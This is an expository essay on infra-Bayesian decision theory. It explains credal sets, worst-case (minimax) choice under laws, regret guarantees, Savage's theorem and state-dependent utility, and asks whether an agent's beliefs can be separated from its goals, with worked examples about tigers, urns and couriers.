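# Why infra-Bayesian agents cannot fully separate beliefs from goals

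## Credal sets, laws and worst-case choice

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of agents that learn about an unknown world while acting in it. AI alignment theorists Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed it as a replacement for Bayesian decision theory. A Bayesian agent holds one probability distribution over the ways the world might be and takes the action with the best expected result. Each hypothesis of an infra-Bayesian agent is a set of probability distributions, and the agent rates a course of action by the worst expected result the set permits.

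A Bayesian agent's beliefs are probabilities and its goals are utilities, and one can specify either without knowing the other. If an agent instead has a set of distributions and a worst-case rule, its choices depend on the worst distribution in the set, and one can't identify that distribution without first specifying which outcomes are bad.

The theory appeared in August 2020 as a series of online posts. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Kosoy) credits Kosoy with almost all of the ideas and theorems, and Appel, who posts as Diffractor, with writing them up and fleshing out the proofs. They built on imprecise probability, an older branch of decision theory. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) recounts that the philosopher Isaac Levi coined the term "credal set" for a closed convex set of distributions that represents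 a belief, and that Peter Walley built a general theory around such sets. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2021), Kosoy said that the new part was the link to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from the results of their own actions. Kosoy and Appel now advise newcomers to start with Brittany Gelb's five-part *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead of the 2020 posts, whose notation is obsolete.

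### The classical learning agent

*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, Gelb's primer on the classical theory, uses the example of a bird in front of three levers. In each round, the bird steps on a lever (the action) and sees whether seeds fall from a feeder (the observation). The record of all rounds is called a history.

An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation after any history of actions and observations. In the simplest case, each lever has a fixed chance of giving a reward. The chance can also depend on the past, so that a lever gives a reward with certainty if the bird used a different one last time, and with probability 1/2 otherwise. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action after any history. Together, an environment $\mu$ and a policy $\pi$ determine the probability of every history. A history's probability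 is the product of the probabilities that $\mu$ gives to each of its observations in turn if all its actions are the ones $\pi$ prescribes, and zero otherwise. We write $\mu^\pi$ for the resulting distribution.

Policies in this theory are deterministic. An agent that wants to randomize has to use a random number generator that is part of the environment. Diffractor and Kosoy prefer this because a policy with built-in randomness assumes a source of random bits that nothing else in the world can read or tamper with.

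The bird's goal enters as a loss function: a number for each history, lower being better. Give each round a momentary loss $\ell$, say 0 for seeds and 1 for no seeds, and add up the rounds with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$L_\gamma(h)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\ell(h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history up to round $t$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the first three rounds have weights 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights sum to one, so the total stays between 0 and 1 even over an infinite future. A very hungry bird has a low $\gamma$, while a patient bird has a $\gamma$ close to 1 and can use early rounds to try out levers.

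The expected loss of a policy is the average of $L$ over the histories that it may produce, $\mathbb{E}_{\mu^\pi}[L]$. A bird that knew the levers would simply minimize this. A bird that does not know them needs a prior $\zeta$, a probability distribution over hypotheses held before any observation, and the Bayesian choice is the policy with the lowest average expected loss, $\sum_\mu \zeta(\mu)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu^\pi}[L]$. Regret measures what the ignorance costs:

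$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\mu,L)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu^\pi}[L]-\min_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_{\mu^{\pi'}}[L]$$

The regret of a policy in an environment $\mu$ is its expected loss minus the expected loss of a bird that knew $\mu$ from the start. If the levers pay with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, a bird that always uses the worst lever has an expected loss of 0.8, the lowest possible expected loss is 0.2, and the regret is 0.6. A class of environments is learnable if there is a family of policies whose regret goes to zero in every environment in the class as the horizon grows.

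### When the true environment is missing from the prior

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if a Bayesian agent's prior gives the true environment any positive probability, the agent's predictions eventually match what happens under the policy it follows. A situation that meets this condition is called realizable. In a non-realizable situation, the true environment is not among the agent's precise hypotheses, and the theorem does not apply.

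How much harm this does depends on the case. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, the opening part of Gelb's series, compares two coin sequences seen by the same agent. The agent believes that the flips are independent, with a fixed but unknown bias, and starts with all biases equally likely. After $k$ heads in $n$ flips, it predicts heads with probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$. If the coin in fact alternates strictly between heads and tails, the prediction settles at 1/2, which misses the pattern but is a tolerable summary. In the other sequence, the coin produces one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After seven flips the agent has seen five heads and predicts heads with probability 6/9, or 2/3, but the next eight flips are all tails. The agent makes the same mistake at the end of every later run of heads, and each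 time it takes longer to correct.

Kosoy described a more troubling failure to Filan (2022), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. In the example, the even bits of a long string follow a simple pattern, and the odd bits follow nothing that the agent can model. A Bayesian agent can end up with wrong beliefs about even the regular bits, because every hypothesis in its prior must also predict the odd bits, and failures there distort the weights it gives the hypotheses.

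An agent cannot simply add hypotheses until the truth is among them, because it has to compute with them. Each hypothesis must therefore be simpler than the agent, while the world contains the agent and much else. Kosoy told Filan that "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". Self-reference adds to the problem, since an agent that received a perfect prediction of its own next act could do the opposite. Other agents cause the same problem, as an example from Kosoy and Pathak shows. Alice and Bob play a game, each assuming that the other's strategy lies in some class. The strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may itself fall outside it, and then at least one player faces an opponent whose strategy is not among their hypotheses.

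In theory, a large enough agent avoids this difficulty. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, gives some prior probability to every computable environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019) objects that this defines rationality only for an agent far bigger than the world it has to learn about. It grants that Bayes' rule still makes some sense without realizability, as a way to shift trust among a panel of experts, none of whom need be right.

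A reader of Gelb's opening post objected that a learner can sometimes recognize a hypothesis that it cannot compute. Suppose an unknown function labels each network of points either with the size of its largest fully connected group or with the size of its largest group containing no connections. Both numbers are NP-hard to compute in general, but one query identifies the function, because a completely connected network of $n$ points gets the label $n$ in the first case and 1 in the second. The reply under *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* accepts the example but argues that it doesn't help much, because such classes are rare outside contrived cases and it would be extraordinary for a learnable class that someone could actually specify to contain an exact description of the universe. That seems right for agents in the open world, but the argument is weaker for an agent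 in a board game, where realizability is often a fair assumption.

### Credal sets

An agent that cannot describe the whole world may still be able to describe part of it. For example, Daniel Ellsberg discussed an urn in 1961 that holds 100 balls, each red or black, and the observer does not know how many are red. A Bayesian must still name a probability for drawing red, presumably 1/2. An infra-Bayesian can instead keep the whole set of probabilities from 0 to 1. If the observer then learns that at most 25 balls are red, the set shrinks to the probabilities from 0 to 1/4.

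Both intervals are credal sets. A credal set is a nonempty, closed, convex set of probability distributions, with no weights on its members. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, here the value 1/4. "Convex" means that it contains every mixture of its members. An example shows why convexity is needed. If the observer learned instead that the urn has either at most 25 red balls or at least 75, the possible chances of drawing red would form two separate intervals, which contain 1/4 and 3/4 but not 1/2. Yet someone might have tossed a fair coin to choose between an urn with 25 red balls and one with 75, which would make the chance of drawing red exactly 1/2. Since the observer cannot rule out either urn, they also cannot rule out such a toss, so the set should contain 1/2 as well.

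A credal set differs from a cautious Bayesian prior in that it assigns no weights to its members. A uniform prior over the interval from 0 to 1/4, by contrast, gives a single probability of 1/8 for drawing red. Economists call uncertainty Knightian, after Frank Knight, when there is no basis for such weights.

In richer settings, a credal set can record one regularity and leave everything else open. Diffractor and Kosoy's stock example is a sequence in which "every other bit is a 0". The matching credal set contains every distribution under which those bits are certainly 0. The remaining bits can follow any distribution, including ones no computer could calculate.

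### Laws, Murphy and the minimax rule

An urn does not react to the observer. For an agent that acts, the hypothesis has to cover what follows from each way of acting, and so an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a law: it assigns to each policy a credal set over histories. (Older texts say "belief function", and Gelb says "crisp causal law".) One obtains a law $\Lambda$ from any collection $\mathcal{E}$ of environments by letting each of them run against the policy and closing the result under mixtures and limits:

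$$\Lambda(\pi)=\overline{\mathrm{ch}}\,\{\mu^\pi : \mu\in\mathcal{E}\}$$

The symbol $\overline{\mathrm{ch}}$ stands for the closed convex hull, the smallest closed convex set that contains the listed distributions.

Gelb's example in *Crisp Supra Decision Processes* is about a population of Sumatran tigers. Each year a conservation group either works against poaching or does nothing. If it works against poaching, the chance that the population dies out that year is 0.06. If it does nothing, the chance depends on how well the tigers' habitats connect. It is 0.2 if connectivity is 25% and 0.08 if connectivity is 50%. Connectivity is hard to measure, so the group can say only that the chance lies between 0.08 and 0.2. The corresponding law covers every environment that respects these limits, so the group doesn't have to pick one. The chance could be the same every year, drift over time, or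 depend on what the group did a decade ago.

To pick a policy under a law, infra-Bayesians imagine an adversary, Murphy, who sees the policy and then selects the worst distribution that the law allows. The worst-case expected loss of $\pi$ is the result of Murphy's selection, and the minimax rule chooses the policy that makes it as small as possible:

$$\pi^*\in\arg\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\rho\in\Lambda(\pi)}\mathbb{E}_\rho[L]$$

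The innermost term is the expected loss under one distribution $\rho$. Murphy chooses the $\rho$ that makes this loss largest, and the agent chooses the policy that minimizes that worst-case loss. *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability* shows that a worst distribution and a best policy always exist when there are finitely many actions and observations and the loss varies continuously with the history, as a discounted loss does.

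Suppose that, over a single year, the tigers' extinction carries a loss of 100 and anti-poaching work a loss of 10. Anti-poaching work then has an expected loss of 10 + 6 = 16, and Murphy has nothing to choose. Doing nothing has an expected loss between 8 and 20, and Murphy picks 20. Since 16 is less than 20, the minimax rule selects anti-poaching work. A Bayesian who put equal weight on the two ends of the interval would do nothing, because the expected loss would be 14.

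Murphy's choice depends on the loss function as well as the law. The worst case for the conservation group is the 0.2 end of the interval, but for a logging company that loses money as long as the tigers survive, the worst case of doing nothing is 0.08. Both have the same law and the same knowledge about tigers.

Regret carries over with the worst case in place of the plain expectation:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\Lambda,L)=\max_{\rho\in\Lambda(\pi)}\mathbb{E}_\rho[L]-\min_{\pi'}\max_{\rho\in\Lambda(\pi')}\mathbb{E}_\rho[L]$$

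A policy's regret under a law is its worst-case expected loss minus the lowest worst-case expected loss that any policy achieves under that law. Doing nothing about the tigers has a regret of 20 − 16 = 4.

Murphy is only a device for calculation in the conservation group's case, but in other problems the adversary is real. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a powerful predictor, Omega, who has two yes-or-no questions. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, independently of the other. Omega asks one question, and the player may refuse to bet or bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian, has a joint distribution over the answers and Omega's choice of question. Under any such distribution, at least one answer to each question has a probability of 1/2 or more given that Omega asks it, so Bob always expects some bet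 to gain him at least 5 cents, and he bets. But Omega knows the true answers, foresees Bob's, and asks a question Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob therefore wins only when he would get both questions right, which happens a quarter of the time, and he loses an average of 47.5 cents a round (0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1). Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that includes every way Omega's choice could depend on the answers. She refuses to bet because any plan to bet has a negative worst case, while refusing has a worst case of zero.

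### A prior over laws

An agent that assumed the worst about everything would be useless, and commenters on the 2020 posts said so. If a meteor could come through the ceiling at any moment, why plan for anything else? The answer is that an infra-Bayesian agent usually has many laws and a prior over them. It takes the worst case within each law and the ordinary average across laws:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\sum_i \zeta(\Lambda_i)\max_{\rho\in\Lambda_i(\pi)}\mathbb{E}_\rho[L]$$

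Here $\zeta(\Lambda_i)$ is the prior probability of the law $\Lambda_i$. Suppose the conservation group also takes seriously a law under which the habitats certainly connect well, so that doing nothing carries an extinction risk of exactly 0.08. With half the prior on each law, doing nothing scores (20 + 8)/2 = 14, which is better than the 16 for patrols, so the group now does nothing. Patrols would score better only if the group put more than two thirds of its prior on the vaguer law. Averaging regret across the laws, instead of worst-case expected loss, ranks the policies in the same order, because it subtracts the same constant from every policy's score.

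A reply under the post by Diffractor and Kosoy treats the meteor similarly. The agent gives 95% weight to a law on which life goes on as usual and 5% to one on which anything might happen. Every policy has the same terrible worst case under the second law, so that law adds the same amount to every score and doesn't affect the choice. The commenter was not quite satisfied, because some things, like tearful goodbyes, keep their value even when a meteor is falling. According to the reply, an agent with a single law that leaves the meteor wholly open would indeed spend its time on goodbyes. But at a weight of 5%, the meteor can prompt only precautions that sacrifice little if it never comes, such as calling one's parents. The agent's behavior therefore depends heavily on whether its uncertainty is between laws, which it weights, or within a single law.

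Kosoy pointed out to Filan that a single law can also replace the prior over laws. For each policy, the new law's credal set contains every average, weighted by the prior, of one distribution from each original law's credal set. Its worst case equals the weighted sum of the original laws' worst cases. Similarly, a Bayesian's prior over environments amounts to one mixed environment. An infra-Bayesian agent can then fix a policy for all possible histories in advance. To revise its beliefs midway without contradicting that policy, it needs more general objects than credal sets.

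### What the worst case guarantees

Pessimism would be a poor reason to adopt the rule. Kosoy and Appel's reason is a performance guarantee, and the proof takes one line. Say that the true environment $\mu$ obeys a law $\Lambda$ if $\mu^\pi$ belongs to $\Lambda(\pi)$ for every policy $\pi$. Then, for every policy,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu^\pi}[L]\;\le\;\max_{\rho\in\Lambda(\pi)}\mathbb{E}_\rho[L]$$

because the largest value over a set is at least the value at any one member. The right-hand side is exactly what the minimax rule makes small. So if the world obeys the law, the agent does at least as well as the law promises, and it does better whenever the world is kinder than Murphy. Nothing in the argument requires the agent to be able to write $\mu$ down.

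Filan asked Kosoy what would go wrong if the agent just averaged over the set. Kosoy replied that any average turns the set back into a single distribution, so, as in the Bayesian case, the agent has a guarantee only if the truth matches something in its prior. With the worst-case rule, the guarantee holds as long as the truth lies somewhere inside the set.

An agent also has to find out which laws hold. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study an agent that faces the same kind of decision $T$ times, with rewards in place of losses. The agent knows a class of candidate models, each of which assigns a convex set of outcome distributions to every action. In each round, the outcome distribution can be any member of the true model's set for the chosen action, and it can depend on the agent's past behavior. Several models can be true at once, because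 a loose constraint and a tight one may both hold. An agent with low regret on all the true models earns, on average, at least roughly the value guaranteed by the most favorable one, so it can benefit from learning a tight law even when a loose one also holds. In the linear case that Kosoy and Pathak study, total regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so the shortfall per round shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$. With a hundred times as many rounds, it falls to about a tenth.

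Part of this success comes from using an easier benchmark. Much work on adversarial learning compares the agent with the best fixed choice in hindsight. Infra-Bayesian regret compares it with the best worst-case value under the true law, which Kosoy and Pathak acknowledge is easier to match. Appel and Kosoy defend this benchmark with a family of decision problems in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the horizon, so an agent held to that standard could not learn them in any reasonable time.

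Even a learner that needs few observations may take impossibly long to compute what to do with them. Kosoy and Pathak found an algorithm that runs in polynomial time when rewards are linear and each hypothesis is a set of linear constraints on the average outcome. They also showed that several small generalizations are NP-hard. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presented the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, built for small problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. In a test environment with Knightian uncertainty, the agent had lower worst-case regret than classical agents. Its decision rule is designed to limit worst-case regret, so the result is better evidence that the agent works as intended than that worst-case regret is the right thing to care about.

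## What it means to separate beliefs from goals

The cryptographer Wei Dai asked in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009) why human preferences divide into beliefs and values at all. The division matters because people think beliefs can be wrong in a way that values cannot. Dai's example was Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that would work out what an idealized humanity would want. The AI would replace people's wrong beliefs with right ones but treat their values with much more respect, so it would have to distinguish the two.

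"Beliefs are separate from goals" can mean at least four things:

1. Identification: an agent's choices reveal one probability function and one utility function. (Utility is loss with the sign reversed, so higher is better.)
2. Free combination: any prior can go with any utility function.
3. Updating: what an agent comes to believe on given evidence does not depend on its utility function.
4. Evaluation: one can judge beliefs good or bad without mentioning goals.

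Bayesian theory does well on updating and surprisingly badly on identification, even though identification is the claim with a famous theorem behind it.

### Savage's theorem

In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti proposed measuring an agent's degrees of belief by the bets it would accept. But whether an agent accepts a bet also depends on how much it wants the prize. Someone who turns down a bet on rain may think rain is unlikely, or may just have little use for the money.

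Leonard Savage offered a way to recover both parts in 1954. He starts with a set of states of the world, one of which is the true one, and a set of consequences. An act assigns a consequence to each state. For example, carrying an umbrella leads to "dry but encumbered" whether or not it rains. Suppose we know which of any two acts an agent prefers. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, states the theorem as an equivalence: the preferences satisfy Savage's axioms if and only if there are a probability $p$ and a utility function $u$ such that the agent ranks every act $f$ by its expected utility. With finitely many states, this is

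$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s))$$

The probability is unique, and the utility function is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit. So anyone who accepts the axioms has to choose as if they held exactly one probability distribution.

### The independence axiom

The theorem relies mainly on an axiom called the sure-thing principle. Suppose two acts have the same consequences whenever some event fails to occur. Replacing those shared consequences with any others, again the same for both acts, must not change the agent's preference between the acts. The version for lotteries is called independence. *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, an earlier post by Dai, states that an agent prefers $A$ to $B$ if and only if it prefers $pA+(1-p)C$ to $pB+(1-p)C$, for any $C$ and any probability $p$. (We need $p$ above zero, or the two mixtures are the same.) Informally, what you want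 to happen in one possible world doesn't depend on what happens in the others.

Dai illustrated this with three boxes. Two are transparent and free, and hold an apple and an orange. The third is opaque, costs a penny, and holds an apple or an orange depending on a coin flip. Dai first argued that an expected utility maximizer never has a reason to buy the opaque box, because it can take whichever fruit it prefers for free. He then noticed that you might prefer an apple if the coin lands heads and an orange if it lands tails. If the opaque box is filled the same way, it is the best choice.

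Independence does rule out preferring both possible opaque boxes to both transparent ones. Let $a_H$ be the utility of an apple if the coin lands heads, multiplied by the probability of heads, and define $a_T$, $o_H$ and $o_T$ in the same way. The opaque boxes are worth $a_H+o_T$ and $o_H+a_T$, and the transparent ones are worth $a_H+a_T$ and $o_H+o_T$. Both pairs have the same total, so the opaque boxes can't both be better than both transparent ones.

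The independence axiom concerns alternatives, only one of which will happen. A reader objected that a Nintendo game is worth more to someone who has a Nintendo. Dai replied that the console and the game belong to the same possible world, where the value of one thing can depend on another. The axiom only rules out such dependence between worlds, which is why one can give each world its own utility and then take a weighted average.

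Worst-case choice violates the axiom. Formenti uses another of Daniel Ellsberg's urns, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A bet on red wins with probability 1/3, while a bet on black might have no chance of winning, so an agent that goes by the worst case prefers red. If both bets also win on yellow, the agent switches to the bet that includes black, because "black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3 whatever the proportion, while "red or yellow" might win with a probability of only 1/3. The agent switches even though the only change, the result of drawing yellow, is the same for both bets. No single probability distribution fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the opposite.

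Many people choose this way, and Formenti argues that they can be right to, at least when the stakes are high. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler weakened the axiom to allow such choices. Their theory, maxmin expected utility, uses the same minimax rule as the infra-Bayesian agent, but with utilities instead of losses. The agent's beliefs are now a set of probability distributions instead of a single one.

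### Losses that depend on the state

Even if an agent satisfies all of Savage's axioms, we can't infer its beliefs from its choices without assuming something about its goals. In the tiger example, patrols have an expected loss of 16 however well the habitats connect, while doing nothing has an expected loss of 8 if they connect well and 20 if they connect poorly. We now also assume that a survey at the end of the year will show how well the habitats connected, so a group's loss can depend on that.

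One conservation group gives good and poor connectivity weights of 0.5 each. Its expected loss is 16 for patrols and 14 for doing nothing. A second group gives good connectivity a weight of 0.9 and poor connectivity 0.1, but multiplies every loss by nine if connectivity is poor. Its expected loss is 0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × 9 × 16 = 28.8 for patrols and 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 9 × 20 = 25.2 for doing nothing. The second group's expected loss is 1.8 times the first group's for these and all other policies, so the two groups always make the same choice, even though the first considers poor connectivity five times as likely as the second does.

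This works for any two distributions $p$ and $q$ that give every state a positive probability:

$$\sum_s p(s)\,L(s)=\sum_s q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,L(s)\right]$$

The left side is the expected loss under $p$. The right side is the expected loss under $q$ of an agent whose loss in each state is multiplied by $p(s)/q(s)$. Choices therefore determine the products of probability and loss, but not how to split them. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) concludes that choices identify probability and utility only as a pair, and that even then behavior cannot show which pair is correct.

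Savage's uniqueness result survives because it compares only pairs of probability and utility in which a consequence has the same utility in every state. His axiom P3, which Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) call his state-independence postulate in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, constrains the agent's preferences between consequences. It doesn't require constant utility across states, because multiplying all losses in a state by nine leaves those preferences unchanged. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, therefore calls constant utility a convention, which no choice between acts could refute. Savage acknowledged the difficulty in a letter to the economist Robert Aumann, which Tsakas (2023) quotes in *Belief identification by proxy*: "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it".

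Tsakas's example shows that the rescaling can reflect a realistic difference in what someone values. A man is paralyzed but may recover within the year. His wife is indifferent about an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralyzed. If money is worth the same to her in both cases, she must put his chance of recovery at 0.9. But she may well value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If she values it nine times as much, the same indifference implies a chance of 0.5.

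Tsakas proposes avoiding this problem with a question in which she has no stake. Suppose the husband is in a drug trial, with an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares which he got, so her bets on that question reveal her beliefs about it. Say she puts the chance that he got the drug at 0.6 if he recovered and 0.4 if he did not. These average to the known 0.5 only if she gives recovery in the trial a probability of 0.5. The method still assumes something about what she wants, but the assumption is more believable.

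Credal sets are less exposed to this problem than single distributions. Suppose Murphy may give the two states weights of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, or any mixture of these pairs. We again multiply losses in the second state by nine and adjust the weights to compensate. Expected losses grow by a factor of 1.8 under the first pair, as before, but by only about 1.1 under the second. Because Murphy compares the pairs with each other, this difference can change the worst case and therefore the agent's choice. Baccelli proves that choices can determine the whole set if it has finitely many corners and enough variety among them, provided that the rescaling of utility is the same for every act. He also warns that a set recovered from choices may mix the agent's beliefs with its dislike of uncertainty.

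### Mixing probability and utility

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a version of decision theory in which beliefs and goals are even harder to tell apart. The agent ranks events, including its own actions, instead of Savage's acts. Each event $E$ has a probability $P(E)$ and an expected utility $V(E)$, which is the average utility if $E$ happens. Let $Q(E)=P(E)\,V(E)$. When two events exclude each other, the $P$ of "one or the other" is the sum of their $P$s, and the same is true of $Q$. The agent ranks events by the ratio $Q/P$. Samet and Schmeidler (2019) describe Bolker's axioms as guaranteeing that preferences can be represented by such a ratio of two measures.

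Abram Demski, in *probability is real and value is complex*, draws each event as an arrow with $P$ as its horizontal coordinate and $Q$ as its vertical one. The steeper the arrow, the better the event. If we rotate all the arrows by the same angle $\theta$, the order of their slopes stays the same, as long as no arrow turns so far that its probability stops being positive:

$$P'=P\cos\theta-Q\sin\theta,\qquad Q'=P\sin\theta+Q\cos\theta$$

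Dividing the new $P'$ by its total gives another probability function, and $Q'/P'$ is the corresponding expected utility. Preferences are unchanged, but some of what was counted as utility is now counted as probability.

In Demski's example, a traveler can go left or right and may be in either of two worlds. In the left world, the left path has a utility of 1 and the right path −1. In the right world, the left path has a utility of −0.5 and the right path 0.5. All four combinations are equally likely, so going left has an expected utility of 0.25 and going right −0.25. After a rotation by 30 degrees, the expected utilities are about 0.97 and 0.29, so the traveler still goes left. But the probability of being in the left world, which was 50% for either path, is now about 25% if the traveler goes left and 69% if the traveler goes right, as though the choice of path were evidence about which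 world this is.

Commenters doubted that this shows much about belief. One preferred to derive probabilities from conditions on coherent belief before introducing utilities. Another pointed out that a traveler who thinks the worlds equally likely whichever path they take has already ruled out the rotated version. Demski agrees that the correlation is odd and that Savage's axioms exclude the rotation, but thinks they do so by "cheating". The commenters seem right that a person's own view would settle which version to use. But that view is information beyond the person's preferences, and Steele and Stefánsson (2020) write in *Notes to Decision Theory* that preferences in this theory do not determine a single probability function.

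Dai tentatively suggested that people separate beliefs from goals in the particular way they do because it is convenient. An agent with one probability function and one utility function has to revise only the probability function when it learns something. And if people share a prior and differ mostly in their utilities, they can tell each other their conclusions without handing over all the evidence.

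### Which beliefs go with which goals

It is almost trivially true that a Bayesian agent can combine any beliefs with any goals. If the loss is between 0 and 1, every policy has an expected loss under every prior, and the theory allows any prior to be paired with any such loss. Steele and Stefánsson's *Decision Theory* describes the standard theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable.

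The freedom to combine any prior with any goal guarantees only that an agent is consistent, not that it will learn. *Rationality of Belief* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of a graduate student who is certain that he is one of the best economists in the world. When he fails his exams, he applies Bayes' rule and concludes that his professors aren't clever enough to appreciate him. He may satisfy all of Savage's axioms throughout.

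Updating gives the clearest separation. After a history $h$, a Bayesian changes the probability of each environment $\mu$ by the rule

$$\zeta(\mu\mid h)=\frac{\zeta(\mu)\,\mu(h)}{\sum_\nu \zeta(\nu)\,\nu(h)}$$

where $\mu(h)$ is the probability that $\mu$ gives to the observations in $h$, given the actions in it. The loss function appears nowhere. Suppose the conservation group and the logging company both start at even odds on the tigers' habitats, and both read a report that is three times as likely if connectivity is poor. Both now give poor connectivity a probability of 3/4, though one hopes that the tigers survive and the other does not. Karni lists this among the basic ideas of Bayesian decision theory: information changes what an agent chooses by changing its beliefs, and leaves its tastes alone.

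Goals still affect which evidence an agent collects. A very hungry bird may never try the third lever and so never find out what it does. But two birds with the same prior and the same history have the same beliefs, whatever they want.

New evidence doesn't always solve the identification problem, either. After the same report, the group that started with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 moves to 0.75 and 0.25. Because its losses are ninefold, it expects a loss of 48 from patrols and 51 from doing nothing. The group that started at even odds expects losses of 16 and 17. Both switch to patrols, so an observer still can't tell them apart. But when an agent can influence the outcome, as an insured person can by taking care, Karni reports that an insurer who ascribes the wrong pair of beliefs and utilities to a customer may fit the customer's present preferences perfectly and still mispredict their preferences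 after new information.

### Judging a belief on its own

Most people think the graduate student's belief is a bad one, and they don't need to know what he wants to think so. Gilboa and colleagues give the example of someone buying a painting, who can be wrong about how likely it is to be stolen but not about which painting she likes more. Consistency can't explain this difference, because the theory requires both beliefs and tastes to be consistent. Beliefs need a further standard, such as fit with the evidence or accuracy. Statisticians measure accuracy with scoring rules, which compare stated probabilities with what happened.

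Philosophers disagree about whether such a standard can be independent of goals. Skipper's *Unifying Epistemic and Practical Rationality* sets out the usual argument that it has to be. What it is rational to do depends partly on what it is rational to believe. In an example adapted from David Christensen, Charlie has eaten soap many times and hated it every time, but he is still sure that the next bar will taste great. When he eats it, he does what his beliefs recommend, so the fault lies in the belief. Defining a rational belief as one that is useful to have would be circular, because we would already need rational beliefs to calculate its expected usefulness.

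The opposing camp, which Skipper traces back at least to W. V. Quine, holds that rational belief is one kind of rational action. Its members ask why anyone should care about true or well-supported beliefs except for what they help people do. Skipper proposes basing both rational belief and rational action on evidential probability, meaning how strongly the evidence supports a claim. The circularity argument is a serious problem for anyone who defines good belief by expected usefulness, but it is compatible with the weaker view that goals help determine which truths are worth having beliefs about.

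### The tests for an infra-Bayesian agent

Each of the four claims becomes a question about laws. Identification depends on whether two different laws can lead to the same choices, and whether they still do when the loss function changes. Free combination holds in the limited sense that every law gives every policy a worst-case expected loss, for any continuous loss function. Whether an agent can learn a class of laws whatever its loss function is a harder question. Updating depends on whether the conservation group and the logging company would still end up with the same beliefs if they had the same law and received the same report. Evaluation depends on whether one law can be better than another before anyone has chosen a loss function.

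A Bayesian's choices reveal its beliefs only if we first make assumptions about its utilities, so an infra-Bayesian agent whose beliefs can't be identified from its choices may be no worse off than a Bayesian. But Bayes' rule doesn't use the loss function, so if an infra-Bayesian agent needs its loss function to update, it departs from the Bayesian division between beliefs and goals.

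## When different credal sets lead to the same decisions

A shopkeeper has to send a parcel and is considering a new courier. The parcel may arrive today ($x$), arrive tomorrow ($y$) or never arrive ($z$), and her losses in these cases are 0, 1/2 and 1. She might have any of these credal sets for the new courier:

- $A$ contains only "$y$ for certain". The parcel will arrive tomorrow.
- $B$ contains all mixtures of $x$ and $z$ in which $z$ has a probability of at most 1/2. The parcel will arrive today or not at all, and the chance that it disappears is no more than even.
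- $C$ contains every distribution with an expected loss of at most 1/2.

The worst-case expected loss is 1/2 for all three. Under $A$, Murphy has nothing to choose. Under $B$, Murphy makes the parcel disappear half the time. Under $C$, Murphy can choose either of these cases but, by definition, nothing worse.

The sets describe the courier very differently. $A$ and $B$ have no distribution in common, because arrival tomorrow is certain under $A$ and impossible under $B$. $C$ contains both $A$ and $B$. On a diagram, $C$ is a triangle whose corners are "$x$ for certain", "$y$ for certain" and the fair mixture of $x$ and $z$. $A$ is the corner "$y$ for certain", and $B$ is the side joining the other two corners.

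The shopkeeper could also use an established courier, who delivers today with probability 0.6 and tomorrow with probability 0.4, for an expected loss of 0.2. With any of the three sets for the new courier, she chooses the established one, and the regret of using the new one is 0.3.

### Decision-equivalence

Write $W_\Lambda(\pi)$ for the worst-case expected loss of a policy $\pi$ under a law $\Lambda$. Two laws are decision-equivalent under a loss function $L$ if they give every available policy the same worst-case expected loss:

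$$W_\Lambda(\pi)=\max_{\rho\in\Lambda(\pi)}\mathbb{E}_\rho[L]=\max_{\rho\in\Lambda'(\pi)}\mathbb{E}_\rho[L]=W_{\Lambda'}(\pi)\quad\text{for every }\pi$$

Decision-equivalent laws have the same optimal policies and the same regret for each policy. Under the minimax rule, the optimal policies are those that minimize $W_\Lambda$, so if $W_\Lambda$ and $W_{\Lambda'}$ are the same function, the same policies minimize both. The minimum is also the same, so each policy's regret, $W_\Lambda(\pi)-\min_{\pi'}W_\Lambda(\pi')$, is the same under both laws. A policy prescribes an action after every history, so the result covers all the agent's responses to evidence as well as its first move.

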